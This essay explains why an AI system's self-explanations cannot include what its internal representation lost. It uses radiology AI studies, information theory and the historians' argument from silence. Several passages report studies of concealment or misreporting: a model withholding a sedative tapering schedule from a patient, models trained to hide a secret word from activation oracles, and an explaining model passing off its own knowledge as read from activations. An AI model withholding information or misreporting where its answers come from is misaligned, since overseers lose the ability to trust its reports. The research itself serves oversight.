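# Why an AI system's explanations leave out what it failed to perceive

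## What an AI system's explanation is built from

Many AI systems can give some explanation of an output, such as a paragraph of reasons, a coloured overlay on an image, a table of scores or a log. The system computes all of these from its internal encoding of the input, so an explanation cannot draw on anything the encoding lacks. Even when something is missing, the explanation usually reads as complete.

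*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) compared 26 recently qualified radiologists with Smarturgences, a commercial AI reader from the French company Milvue. In May 2022, the radiologists took ten mock versions of a UK specialist examination, each with 30 X-rays to call normal or abnormal. Smarturgences read the same 300 images.

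One X-ray showed an adult pelvis in which the right iliac bone, the broad upper part of the hip, had become dense and enlarged. These are signs of Paget's disease, a disorder of bone renewal, and 96% of the radiologists recognised it. The AI reader's result was "normal". Shelmerdine and colleagues explain that nobody had trained the tool to identify Paget's disease. Milvue had trained it on more than 600,000 chest, bone and joint X-rays to detect seven findings: fracture, dislocation, fluid in a joint, fluid around the lung, lung opacity, lung nodules and collapsed lung.

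The tool was right about ten of the 20 images that most of the radiologists got wrong, so this failure doesn't show that it is a poor product. The problem is that the user had only a "normal" to go on, the same result that a healthy pelvis would have produced.

General-purpose models now take in medical images directly and answer in free text. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on the 2025 exam, while five newly certified radiologists scored between 65% and 83%. One question in the study showed an ovarian mass with an obvious nodule on its wall that resembled cancer. All four models chose the right diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule. So a correct answer in free text can still come with an incomplete explanation.

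### From input to representation

A representation is the internal encoding of the input from which a system computes its output. Philosophers and neuroscientists often require more before they call something a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of an internal state: it may carry information about the world, that information may be useful for the system's goals, its format may be one that later stages could use, and those stages may actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the signal that leaves the retina carries information about which object is in view, but it needs a lot more processing before the object is easy to identify from it.

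Simeone (2026), in *Modern Neuromorphic AI*, describes how text usually enters a language model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) gives the example of "guitar" split into "guit" and "ar". The software then replaces each token with an integer from a fixed dictionary and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for that integer. A text of N tokens becomes a table with N columns, one vector in each. For an image, the software cuts the picture into patches of a fixed size, flattens each patch into a string of pixel values and multiplies it by a matrix to get one vector per patch. Further numbers record the position of each token or patch. The network's layers then alternate between mixing information across tokens and transforming each token's vector separately. The vectors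 at every layer are representations of the input.

Any of these steps can lose information, and some of the loss is intended. Baker and colleagues describe one principle under which the best encoding for a task keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the task and nothing else. In their example, an encoding for a rat searching a maze for food can leave out the texture of the walls, but the rat would need that information to find a good place to climb out. Likewise, a system whose only task is to find fractures may not preserve the density of an iliac bone, so its encoding may lack the information needed to answer a later question about bone disease.

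### How a system computes an account of itself

A self-explanation is any account of a system's decision that software computes from the system itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for the reasons that language models write about their own answers. But software also computes heat maps, concept scores and event logs from the system, so they too leave out what the system failed to perceive.

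A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by computing the next token from the tokens so far, appending it and repeating. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the model has no separate access to the process behind its answer. They judge written reasons to be high in plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) but questionable in faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the actual decision process). Still, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models forecast another model's behaviour better when given its explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong forecasts.

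A heat map, or saliency map, colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), most such methods are applied after training. They either analyse signals inside the network, such as gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel), or alter parts of the input and record the effect. The map shows which regions mattered, but not how the system interpreted them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap with text. If the word "Mexican" is highlighted in a restaurant review that a classifier has rated positive, the reader cannot tell whether the classifier interpreted the word as a country or a type of food.

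Concept scores can only cover concepts that someone has thought of beforehand, such as cat whiskers. Researchers collect examples of the concept and test whether the network's internal vectors register it and, in some methods, whether the output depends on it. The score describes what the network encoded, which may not match the picture. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes long blades of grass for whiskers, which produces a whisker score for the grass. Commercial products can combine a heat map with a fixed list of findings. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the chest X-ray reader that *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested on children, outputs a heat map and a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings.

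An event log consists of time-stamped lines that software writes whenever a condition its programmers defined is met, such as when a car's perception module classifies an object as a pedestrian or when the brakes engage. If the module never detects an object, the software writes no detection line for it.

### Five places of loss

A cause can be lost at any of five stages between the world and the person reading about it: the input, the representation, the vocabulary, the report and the reader.

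Sometimes the system's input doesn't include the cause of an event. A doorbell camera that faces the street cannot account for a parcel that disappeared through the back garden. Jacovi and colleagues describe a case in which debris covers a self-driving car's camera and the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car, going too fast, hits a bump it could not observe and crashes into a wall. The software could in principle report the sign and the speed, but only someone who had inspected the road could report the bump.

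In other cases the cause reaches the system but the encoding discards it, as when a phone shrinks a photograph of a contract until the small print is unreadable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent whose training simulator contained no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent's internal state is the same whether or not there is an ambulance in the scene, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because nothing in the simulator distinguishes the two scenes.

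Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a state a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the agent represents as that state. For explanations, it is more useful to define a blind spot broadly, as any difference in the world that leaves no usable difference in the system's representation, whether or not it has caused an error yet. Information lost at the input also creates blind spots. A blind spot does not make the system hesitate. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) infers from an actor's moves what the actor is taking for granted, and finds that an actor who cannot observe colour may act as if the colour were green.

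An explanation vocabulary is the fixed set of concepts, features or labels that an explanation can use. Loss at the vocabulary occurs when no entry fits what the system detected and the explanation gives the nearest one instead. Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, ran three commercial tuberculosis tools on 517 chest X-rays from patients who had some twenty other conditions but not tuberculosis. The tools marked 87% to 97% of the images as abnormal, which is evidence that a tool doesn't always miss what it was not built to find. However, these tools also cover findings such as nodules and fibrosis, and every image in the set was abnormal, so the figures don't show how often the tools would flag a healthy chest. One tool, qXR, suggested tuberculosis in nine of the ten patients with silicosis,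 a lung disease caused by inhaling dust. It had evidently detected something, but the findings on which the study scored it included tuberculosis and not silicosis.

The published result does not show whether the network in the Paget's case discarded the density of the bone or encoded it but had no label for it. The case could therefore belong either here or with the representation.

The report can also fail when every earlier step has worked. A neighbour giving directions to the station may leave out that the bridge is closed, even though she drove past the barrier that morning. To catch a similar omission in an AI system, researchers have to look inside it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents one tool for this, a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs). In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and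 Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a small model to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it, and then asked oracles for the word. Among models that had trained only on this game and would give hints, an oracle with no exposure to the secret during its training named the word in 94% of cases. An oracle that had trained on a model with the same secret named it in only 35%, although the word could still be decoded from the oracle's own internal state. The experiment used only five words and one small model, so the rates may not carry over to other cases, but it does show that an explainer can contain information and still leave it out of its answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer is plain text with no sign of certainty, so the wording doesn't warn readers when this happens.

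The last part of an explanation comes from the reader. An explanation does not remind its reader of what it leaves out, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that people fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Researchers sometimes do this as a matter of policy. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI* used X-rays of dogs and cats, and if a radiologist or the software did not mention an observation that others had made, it counted that observation as judged normal. This is perhaps fair to a specialist who has looked over the whole image, but it may credit software that reports in a fixed set of codes with a judgement it never made.

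"No fracture, no dislocation" reads the same whether someone cropped the X-ray above the diseased bone, the network lost information about the bone's density, the list of findings had no word for the disease, or the system had the word but didn't use it. A reader who overlooks the omission will find nothing in the report to correct the mistake.

### Leaving out, making up and holding back

An omission error leaves out something that was present or that mattered, while a commission error states something false. Medicine applies the same distinction to actions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts failing to recommend an appropriate step as an omission and recommending an inappropriate one as a commission. In its tests of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, up to 24.6% of cases carried potential for severe harm, depending on the system, and omissions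 made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These were errors in advice, not explanations, but the reader is in a similar position because a false statement can be checked, whereas an omission leaves no statement to check.

The balance is different in the study by Miki and colleagues, where 22 of 109 poorly rated answers missed the key lesion and 47 described one that did not exist. Both errors can also occur in the same answer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), describes a scan on which GPT-5, since superseded, failed to report a ballooning at the lower end of the ureter, reported cysts in normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. The invented cysts made its explanation look complete despite the omission.

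Graders also overlook omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used two language models to score medical answers. The more detailed evaluation marked down 551 answers for harmful omission, but the other grader marked no such harm in 477 of them. Gringras attributes this to the scoring rubric. Physicians who applied the same rubric agreed with the lenient grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

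The same benchmark helps to separate a blind spot from deliberate withholding, in which a system has information but its training leads it to withhold it. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop abruptly. Claude Opus gave no tapering schedule in any of five graded answers to the patient but included one in all five answers to a psychiatrist, so it clearly had the information. Llama 4 did poorly in both framings, so its results can't be used to distinguish withholding from incompetence. It is less clear how far the contrast holds beyond single cases, because Claude Opus itself did the detailed evaluation that supports it. The independent grader found almost no difference between framings for Opus and a large one for Llama 4.

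Withheld information and blind spots need different remedies. Asking another question may recover information the system withheld, as may using a tool that reads its activations, which is how the secret words were found. Neither method can recover what the system failed to perceive, because the system doesn't contain that information. There is also a formal proof of this.

An overseer is a person or system that relies on an explanation to judge whether a decision was sound. The explanation states a few factors and leaves out all others. How much the overseer can conclude from an omission depends on whether the system would have mentioned the factor had it been present. The tool that read the pelvic X-ray had long training on fractures, so if it had not mentioned one, that would have been some evidence that there was none. Its failure to mention Paget's disease was not evidence that the disease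 was absent, because the tool could not have named it.

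## The argument that an explanation cannot carry what the system lost

The proof uses four quantities. C is a factor in the world, such as whether a patient has Paget's disease. X is the input, here the pixels of the X-ray. H is the system's representation of X, and E is the self-explanation. The disease changes the pixels, the system encodes the pixels as H, and software computes E from H. These steps form the chain C → X → H → E. The software may also make random choices when it computes E, as a language model usually does when it picks its next token.

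Suppose an X-ray of a diseased pelvis and an X-ray of a healthy one lead to the same H. The software that writes the explanation then works from the same material in both cases, so it will produce the same explanation for both or, if it makes random choices, any given explanation will be equally likely for both. It might occasionally write "Paget's disease", but it would do so just as often for the healthy patient, so a reader could not use the explanation to tell which pelvis is diseased.

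A faithful explanation of the system's own reasons should leave the disease out, because if H is the same with or without the disease, the disease had no influence on the output. But an overseer wants to know whether the decision was sound, and that does depend on the disease. Even a perfectly faithful account of how the tool arrived at "normal" would not include the reason that "normal" was wrong.

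### How much can get through

Often an encoding keeps a blurred trace of a factor instead of erasing it. The general form of the argument covers this case with mutual information, written I(C;H). This is the average amount by which uncertainty about C falls when someone learns H, measured in bits. It is zero if H is no help at all, and for a yes-or-no factor that is present half the time it can be at most one bit. The data-processing inequality is then

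I(C;E) ≤ I(C;H).

The left side is the information the explanation carries about the factor, and the right side is the information the representation carries about it.

The proof adds up what someone would learn about C from receiving H and E in each order. If they start with H, they learn I(C;H), and E then adds nothing, because software made E from H and random choices that have nothing to do with C. If they start with E, they learn I(C;E), and H then adds an amount that may be zero but can't be negative. The total is the same in both orders, so I(C;H) equals I(C;E) plus that amount and can't be smaller than I(C;E). *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses the same steps to prove that information about the objects in an input cannot increase from one layer of a deterministic network to the next, so adding layers does not bring back what an early layer dropped.

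Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the inequality to reports that AI agents write about a piece of evidence, and points to a stronger result that David Blackwell published in 1953. For any decision, the original evidence is at least as useful to an ideal reasoner as any report computed from it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) considers language models that receive a numerical record only through a verbal description, and derives a formula for the minimum uncertainty that remains. The formula has no term for the model's size, its training data or the computation it spends on the answer.

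### A worked example

Let C be present half the time, and let H be a single digit that should be 1 when C is present and 0 when it is absent. The encoding is poor and flips the digit 40% of the time. Before anyone looks at H, the uncertainty about C is one bit. Afterwards there is a 60% chance that the digit is right and a 40% chance that it is wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.

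So H carries about 0.03 bits of information about C. Anyone guessing C from H does best by trusting the digit, which is right 60% of the time. A reader of E can't do better, because any rule for guessing C from E is also an indirect rule for guessing C from H. If the explanation misreports the digit one time in ten, the reader's best accuracy drops to 58%.

| How often the encoding flips C | Information in H about C | Best possible accuracy from any explanation |
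|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| 50% (C wholly lost) | 0 bits | 50% |

Fano's inequality links the last two columns by setting a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. For a yes-or-no factor that is present half the time, the uncertainty about whether a guess with that error rate is correct must be at least one bit minus the information. In this example the minimum error rate is 40%, exactly the encoding's error rate.

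The figures change a lot when C is rare. Suppose that only one patient in 100 has the disease and the encoding still flips the digit 40% of the time. Even when the digit is 1, the chance of disease is only about 1.5%, so a reader who wants to be right as often as possible should ignore the digit and always answer "absent". That reader is right 99% of the time but misses every case. High accuracy therefore does not show that an explanation carries any information about the factor.

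### Whether the encoding really loses anything

For text, the premise that two inputs share an H is hard to satisfy. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard text-only model, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. The distance between the two states varies smoothly with the model's parameters, and such a distance is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. The first case is impossible because one can always construct parameters that separate the two prompts, and neither random initialisation nor ordinary training will land on the thin set. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no pair with the same state. From the internal states of GPT-2 Small, a small, old model, they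 recovered the exact text of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

The strict "cannot" is therefore wrong for anything that was in the prompt of such a model. The information is still in H, so in principle an explanation could include it. In practice, a difference may be in H without any later stage being able to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which carries all the information of the original but is no use to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message adds no information in the sense of the inequality, but it makes much more of the information usable to the reader. Explanations are useful for the same reason, since few people could get anything from thousands of raw activations. If a text model keeps a fact only in a form that neither it nor the explaining software can decode, the fact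 will be missing from the explanation just as if the encoding had erased it. That is why the definition of a blind spot refers to a usable difference. Unlike an erased fact, however, an undecoded one might be recovered with a better tool for reading activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem, and there are reasons to expect losses there. Software that shrinks an image discards detail, and vision encoders give nearly the same vectors to some pairs of images that people easily tell apart. Training can add to the loss. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) consider an input made of two independent parts, only one of which matters for the training task. They prove that the most compact encoding that still serves the task has no information about the other part, because storing any would take up space without helping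 the task. A real network may fall short of this idealised optimum and keep a faint trace of the other part, but Fano's inequality still gives a high error rate for anyone who tries to recover that part from the trace.

### Ways around the representation

The chain also assumes that E depends on the world only through H. An explainer that goes back to the raw input breaks that assumption, and the limit rises from I(C;H) to I(C;X). Its explanation can then include what the encoding lost, but not what never reached the input, such as a bone that someone cropped out of the picture.

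The second look also has to use a different encoding. If a model runs the same image through the same encoder again, it gets the same H. Enlarging one region or passing the image to another model can produce a different H. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* accepts a version of this exception, since a user can put the numerical record into a language model's context. It replies that the model learned from prose and may still handle tables of figures poorly. After a successful second look, an explanation that mentions a dense iliac bone describes the X-ray correctly, but it doesn't explain the original decision, which made no use of the bone.

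A second source of evidence, such as another sensor or a blood test, can supply what the system lost, including factors that never reached the input. An explanation can then include that information. How much the second source helps depends on whether it is independent of the first. In the worked example, suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time and both indicate that C is present. Bara's formula for independent reports then puts the probability of C at 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If the second source merely copied the first, the probability stays at 60%. The two reports look identical in both cases, so a reader has to know where they came from to tell which figure applies.

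Bara also tested what happens when people overlook this. A small language model read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and estimated the total. Bara then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and calculated ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94% of cases with one estimate, but in only 26% with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the range kept narrowing while the memo's own error remained. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it was 93%. Likewise, asking a system to explain itself many times may bring out more of what is in H, but it can't add to H, and agreement between the answers is easy to mistake for confirmation.

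An explanation can also be right because the explaining model draws on general knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tools in which one language model describes another's activations, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 in both roles, the better of two tools answered 64% correctly on average, and the same model scored 64% when given only the original text and no activations. In another experiment, the describing model knew facts that the other model did not, and it gave answers from its own knowledge as if they had come from the activations.

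A correct guess of this kind doesn't violate the inequality. An explainer that always mentions ice on winter roads will often be right, but it will also mention ice on dry days, so its explanation carries no information about today's road. General knowledge therefore narrows the claim. An explanation may correctly name a factor that the system failed to perceive, but it would have named that factor even if it had been absent. The exception is stronger when the model has learned something about the particular case, such as that one bridge on the route freezes early. Bara points out that the model's parameters are then a second source of evidence.

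### Knowing that something is missing

A system may know what kind of thing it cannot perceive without knowing what it has missed. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) develops a logic for this situation. In its example, a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist, knowing that the oncologist is aware of something relevant that the doctor is not, but unable to say what it is. In the logic, it can be true that the doctor knows there is such a thing and false that there is a particular thing the doctor knows about.

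For an AI system, the equivalent is a statement such as "I have no depth sensor". The statement is the same whether the road ahead is clear or blocked, so it carries no information about the obstacle, and the inequality still holds. But it reduces the practical problem, because the overseer learns which measurement to get elsewhere.

Such a list of limits has to come from a source such as a specification or training, and the system can't establish that the list is complete. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) proves this for an agent that satisfies two conditions: it knows only true things, and if one event implies another, then knowing the first means knowing the second. The proof divides all possible states of the world into those the agent's knowledge covers and those it does not. To know that it was in an uncovered state, the agent would have to be in one, by the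 first condition, and also in a covered state, by the second. No state is both, so the agent can never know this. Learning something new shows the agent that its knowledge used to be incomplete, but not whether it still is. The proof concerns knowledge that cannot be mistaken, so a system could still reasonably believe that its list has gaps.

Current models rarely flag even the limits they could recognise. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten vision-language models either the plot summary or the poster of a film and asked them to name its genres and predict what they would answer with both. In the median test, the models predicted a change for 9.6% of films, but their answers changed for 70.1%. When a model flagged its input as insufficient, its answer changed in a median of 77.6% of cases, but these warnings covered only 13.9% of the films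 for which the answer changed. The prompt told models that they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Without that line, two of the models predicted changes for 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%, which is still well below the actual rate.

A system can sometimes do better than a general warning when its measurements in a particular case differ from what its model of the situation predicts. This difference is called a residual, and GPS receivers use residuals to check satellites. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position. With a fifth, the receiver can detect that one satellite is broadcasting a wrong signal, because the five measurements no longer fit any single position. It generally needs a sixth to work out which one is at fault. Similarly, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 registered wheel slip without identifying the person under the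 car.

Residual signals do not defeat the argument either, because they work when the cause has left some trace in the measurements, which means the system had not wholly lost it. They can support an explanation such as "something here is unaccounted for". If a faulty sensor and a trapped object would produce the same residual, no explanation computed from that residual can show which one caused it.

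The residual also has to come from a part of the system that still registers the difference. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs using the internal features of networks trained on a single type of image. For networks trained on medical images, a detector set to accept 95% of legitimate inputs also accepted 53% of pictures of handwritten digits. The training had never required the networks to register that an image was medical, so their features were little help in detecting one that was not. Detectors that used a separate network with broad training accepted only 0.9% of images from outside the training domain. But they also accepted 79.7% of images from unfamiliar classes within it. Larger models may not solve this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues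 that being uncertain about an input, or finding its features unusual, is not the same as the input being of a new kind, and that some errors therefore remain at any scale.

### A framework for detecting an insufficient representation

Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, propose a procedure for finding out what a residual means. They first published it in June 2026 and replaced much of its design in September. They call a representation explanatorily insufficient if it fails to account for observations that matter to the task, even if the system performs well. They mainly distinguish between two causes of the same symptom. In data insufficiency, the available record is too poor to test the representation, while in representation insufficiency, the record is adequate but the representation misses a relevant pattern in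 it.

In this method, the analyst looks for a structured residual, meaning errors that recur in one subgroup, context or period instead of scattering at random. Such a pattern suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. The analyst collects the available observations, states what each one supports, tests whether the representation is sufficient and lists the rival explanations. The analyst then checks whether any change over time is genuine and whether the measurements or the analysis itself created the pattern. The last step is a probe, a new observation or experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. If nothing available can separate them, the correct result is "non-determined".

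Two thought experiments illustrate the distinction between a fault in the representation and a fault in the data. In the first, a classifier is right 95% of the time but keeps failing on a small subgroup, even after retraining. The labels may be wrong, the subgroup may differ from the training data, some context may be missing, or the representation may have merged cases that it should keep apart. An investigator can verify the labels independently, measure the missing context and try a richer representation on the same cases. If the errors persist after the first two checks and only the richer representation removes them, the representation is the likely cause. In the second, errors rise gradually after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibration reveals a constant offset, and correcting it removes the excess errors without any change to the representation, so the fault was in the data.

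All the information that decides between the two diagnoses comes from outside H, through verified labels, a new measurement or a different encoding. The framework is therefore a disciplined way to use second sources, and it is consistent with the inequality. It also requires somebody to have noticed a pattern of errors. One diseased pelvis reported as "normal" would not start the procedure, but a hospital that recorded later diagnoses might find that the tool repeatedly missed the same disease.

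Raynal and colleagues report no experiments. They propose a benchmark with six types of case, including some where the representation is adequate and some where the evidence is inconclusive. They also specify results that would count against their procedure, such as more false alarms than existing methods, or probes no more informative than a general request for more data. They concede that there would be less reason to use it if simpler, standard diagnostics did equally well. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that the procedure would find a failed representation that ordinary error analysis would miss.

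## What silence is worth as evidence

An explanation is silent about a factor when it doesn't mention it. An overseer often has no second sensor or record of past errors to consult, only the explanation. Suppose the explanation of a driving decision doesn't mention ice. How much this should reassure the overseer depends on four probabilities. Let p be the chance of ice before anyone reads the explanation, s the chance that the system perceives ice when there is some, m the chance that it mentions ice it has perceived, and f the chance that it mentions ice when there is none.

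On an icy road the system is silent with probability 1 − sm, and on a clear road with probability 1 − f. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of ice as the icy share of all silent cases:

P(ice | silence) = p(1 − sm) / [p(1 − sm) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 roads are icy, and a system mentions 90% of the ice it perceives and never reports ice that isn't there. If it perceives the ice on 90 of the icy roads, it mentions ice on 81 and is silent on the other 19, as well as on the 900 clear roads. When it is silent, the chance of ice is then 19 in 919, or about 2%. If it perceives the ice on only 30 of the icy roads, it is silent on 73 of them, and the chance is about 7.5%. If it never perceives ice, the chance is 10%, the same as before.

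The explanation could be identical in all three cases, so the overseer has to learn s and m from another source. Because the formula multiplies them, a low s weakens silence as evidence as much as an equally low m. A system that perceives 90% of the ice but mentions only 30% of what it perceives also leaves a 7.5% chance of ice. For the X-ray reader in the Paget's case, m was zero, so its silence would have been uninformative even if it had encoded the bone perfectly.

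The prior probability matters too. If the chance of ice were 50% beforehand, it would still be 16% after the best of the three systems didn't mention any.

The formula assumes that a system never mentions ice it has failed to perceive. This causes no error when f is zero, but otherwise a system can mention unperceived ice by luck. Suppose a blind system mentions ice on one road in five, whatever the conditions. Its answers carry no information, so the chance of ice after silence should stay at 10%, but the formula gives 12%. Replacing 1 − sm with 1 − sm − (1 − s)f corrects this.

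### Asking the same system again

An overseer who doubts a silent answer may ask again, but whether this helps depends on why the system misses things. Suppose, for illustration, that in 10% of the cases where the hazard is present, the system misses it on every query, and that in the other 90% each query has a one in ten chance of missing it. The average miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the same as for the best system above, so one silent answer again leaves about a 2% chance that the hazard is present.

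In the blind cases, the system stays silent however often anyone asks, so repeated answers are not independent tests. When the hazard is present, the chance of five silent answers is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or just over 10%. Someone who treats the answers as independent will multiply by 0.19 each time and get 0.19⁵, or about 0.02%.

| Silent answers in a row | Chance of the hazard if misses were independent | Actual chance of the hazard |
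|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 1.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.1% |

After five answers, the actual risk is about 400 times what the overseer believes it is. The second and third queries caught most of the accidental misses. After that, nearly all the remaining risk is in the blind cases, which more queries can't catch.

A different system may detect what the first is blind to. If it has the same average miss rate but its blind cases are unrelated to the first system's, a single silent answer from it cuts the risk from 1.1% to about 0.2%. If it is blind in exactly the same cases, perhaps because both systems learned from the same images, its answer changes almost nothing. If it is blind in half of the cases that defeat the first system and otherwise misses one time in ten, the risk falls to about 0.6%. So an overseer who wants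 to count agreement between systems as evidence needs to measure how often they miss the same things, not just how often each one misses.

Economists have a similar result about forecasts. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) models agents who observe a changing quantity at different times and forecast its present value. The quantity tends to return to a long-run average, so the older an agent's last observation is, the closer its forecast is to that average. Two agents with old observations will therefore agree closely, although each is very uncertain. Shrestha and colleagues call this "stale consensus". It is only an analogy for shared blind spots, because these agents have outdated information and a blind system has none, but in both cases sources can agree because they lack information.

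### The historians' argument from silence

In history, an argument from silence infers that an event did not happen because a writer who might have mentioned it did not. Gilbert Garraghan's *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), which Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) excerpts, accepts the argument if the writer would certainly have known about the event and, knowing about it, would certainly have mentioned it. In the formula, these two conditions set s and m to one, so the chance that the event happened, given the silence, is zero.

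Garraghan warns that the condition about knowledge can fail even for a writer who seems ideally placed to know. Around the year 405, Augustine knew nothing of the Synod of Sardica, a major church council held about sixty years earlier, although he knew of the rival council that met at the same time and of polemical works that often mention Sardica. A historian who relied on his silence would have wrongly concluded that the synod never took place.

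The condition that a writer would have mentioned a fact depends on the writer's motives. Garraghan expects a writer to report a fact when suppressing it would harm the writer's reputation, family or party, or would help an enemy. An AI system has no family or party to protect, so an overseer needs some other reason to think it would mention what it perceived. The overseer has one if the system was trained to report a particular finding, and a better one if the system has reported that finding in tests.

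According to *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012), the philosopher John Lange argued in 1966 that an argument from silence requires a surviving document whose author meant to list every event of a certain class, and an event in that class that the author could not have overlooked. Because a passenger list is meant to be complete, a name's absence from it is much better evidence that the person was not on board than its absence from a letter home. An AI X-ray reader that scores ten findings is like the passenger list for those ten, but its scores have no bearing on an eleventh. A paragraph of free text is usually more like the letter, since it need not list everything relevant.

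Lange did not think the argument could be conclusive, and called for a historian and a probability theorist to work out guidelines together. Timothy McGrew's *The Argument from Silence* (2014) supplies a probabilistic version. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out three questions McGrew would ask about an alleged event. If it happened, how likely is the author to have noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is the author to have recorded it? If it was recorded, how likely is the record to have survived and reached present-day historians? Multiplying the answers gives roughly the chance that we would have the evidence if the event happened. If each answer is 90% and the event is as likely as not beforehand, silence raises the probability that it did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, the probability stays below 60%.

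If a source notices two-thirds of what matters, records two-thirds of what it notices, and preserves two-thirds of what it records, only about 30% of what matters remains in the record. Many people would regard such a source as fairly good, but it would usually be silent about an event whether or not the event happened.

Milstead extends this to silence at second hand. In the 1870s, Walter Richard Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own book is lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a later church historian, who does not report that Papias mentioned them. This takes six probabilities instead of three, because Papias had to notice, record and transmit the fact, and then Eusebius had to do the same. If each probability is 95%, silence raises an even chance to 79%, about as much as three steps at 90%. If each is 60%, the chance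 rises only to about 51%.

The same multiplication applies when an overseer reads one model's summary of another model's explanation. In the icy roads example, a summary that keeps nine out of ten mentions of ice raises the chance of ice when none is mentioned from 2.1% to 2.9%. If it keeps only half, the chance rises to 6.2%.

### Objections from philosophers

People who distrust arguments from silence often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the phrase to an 1895 article about glaciers, which attributes it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence when he rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land. He reasoned that such a sea would have left traces in many places, and hardly any had been found.

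The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober proved this in 2009, and *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) discusses his proof. If finding evidence would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the hypothesis less probable. The chances of finding it and not finding it add up to one, so if finding it is more likely when the hypothesis is true, not finding it is less likely. Therefore, if a system mentions ice more often on icy roads than on clear ones, its silence is some evidence that the road is clear.

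Sober adds that the evidence is often extremely weak, which may be what people mean by the slogan. If a system perceives ice only 1% of the time when it is present, and mentions 90% of what it perceives, its silence lowers the chance of ice from 10% to 9.9%.

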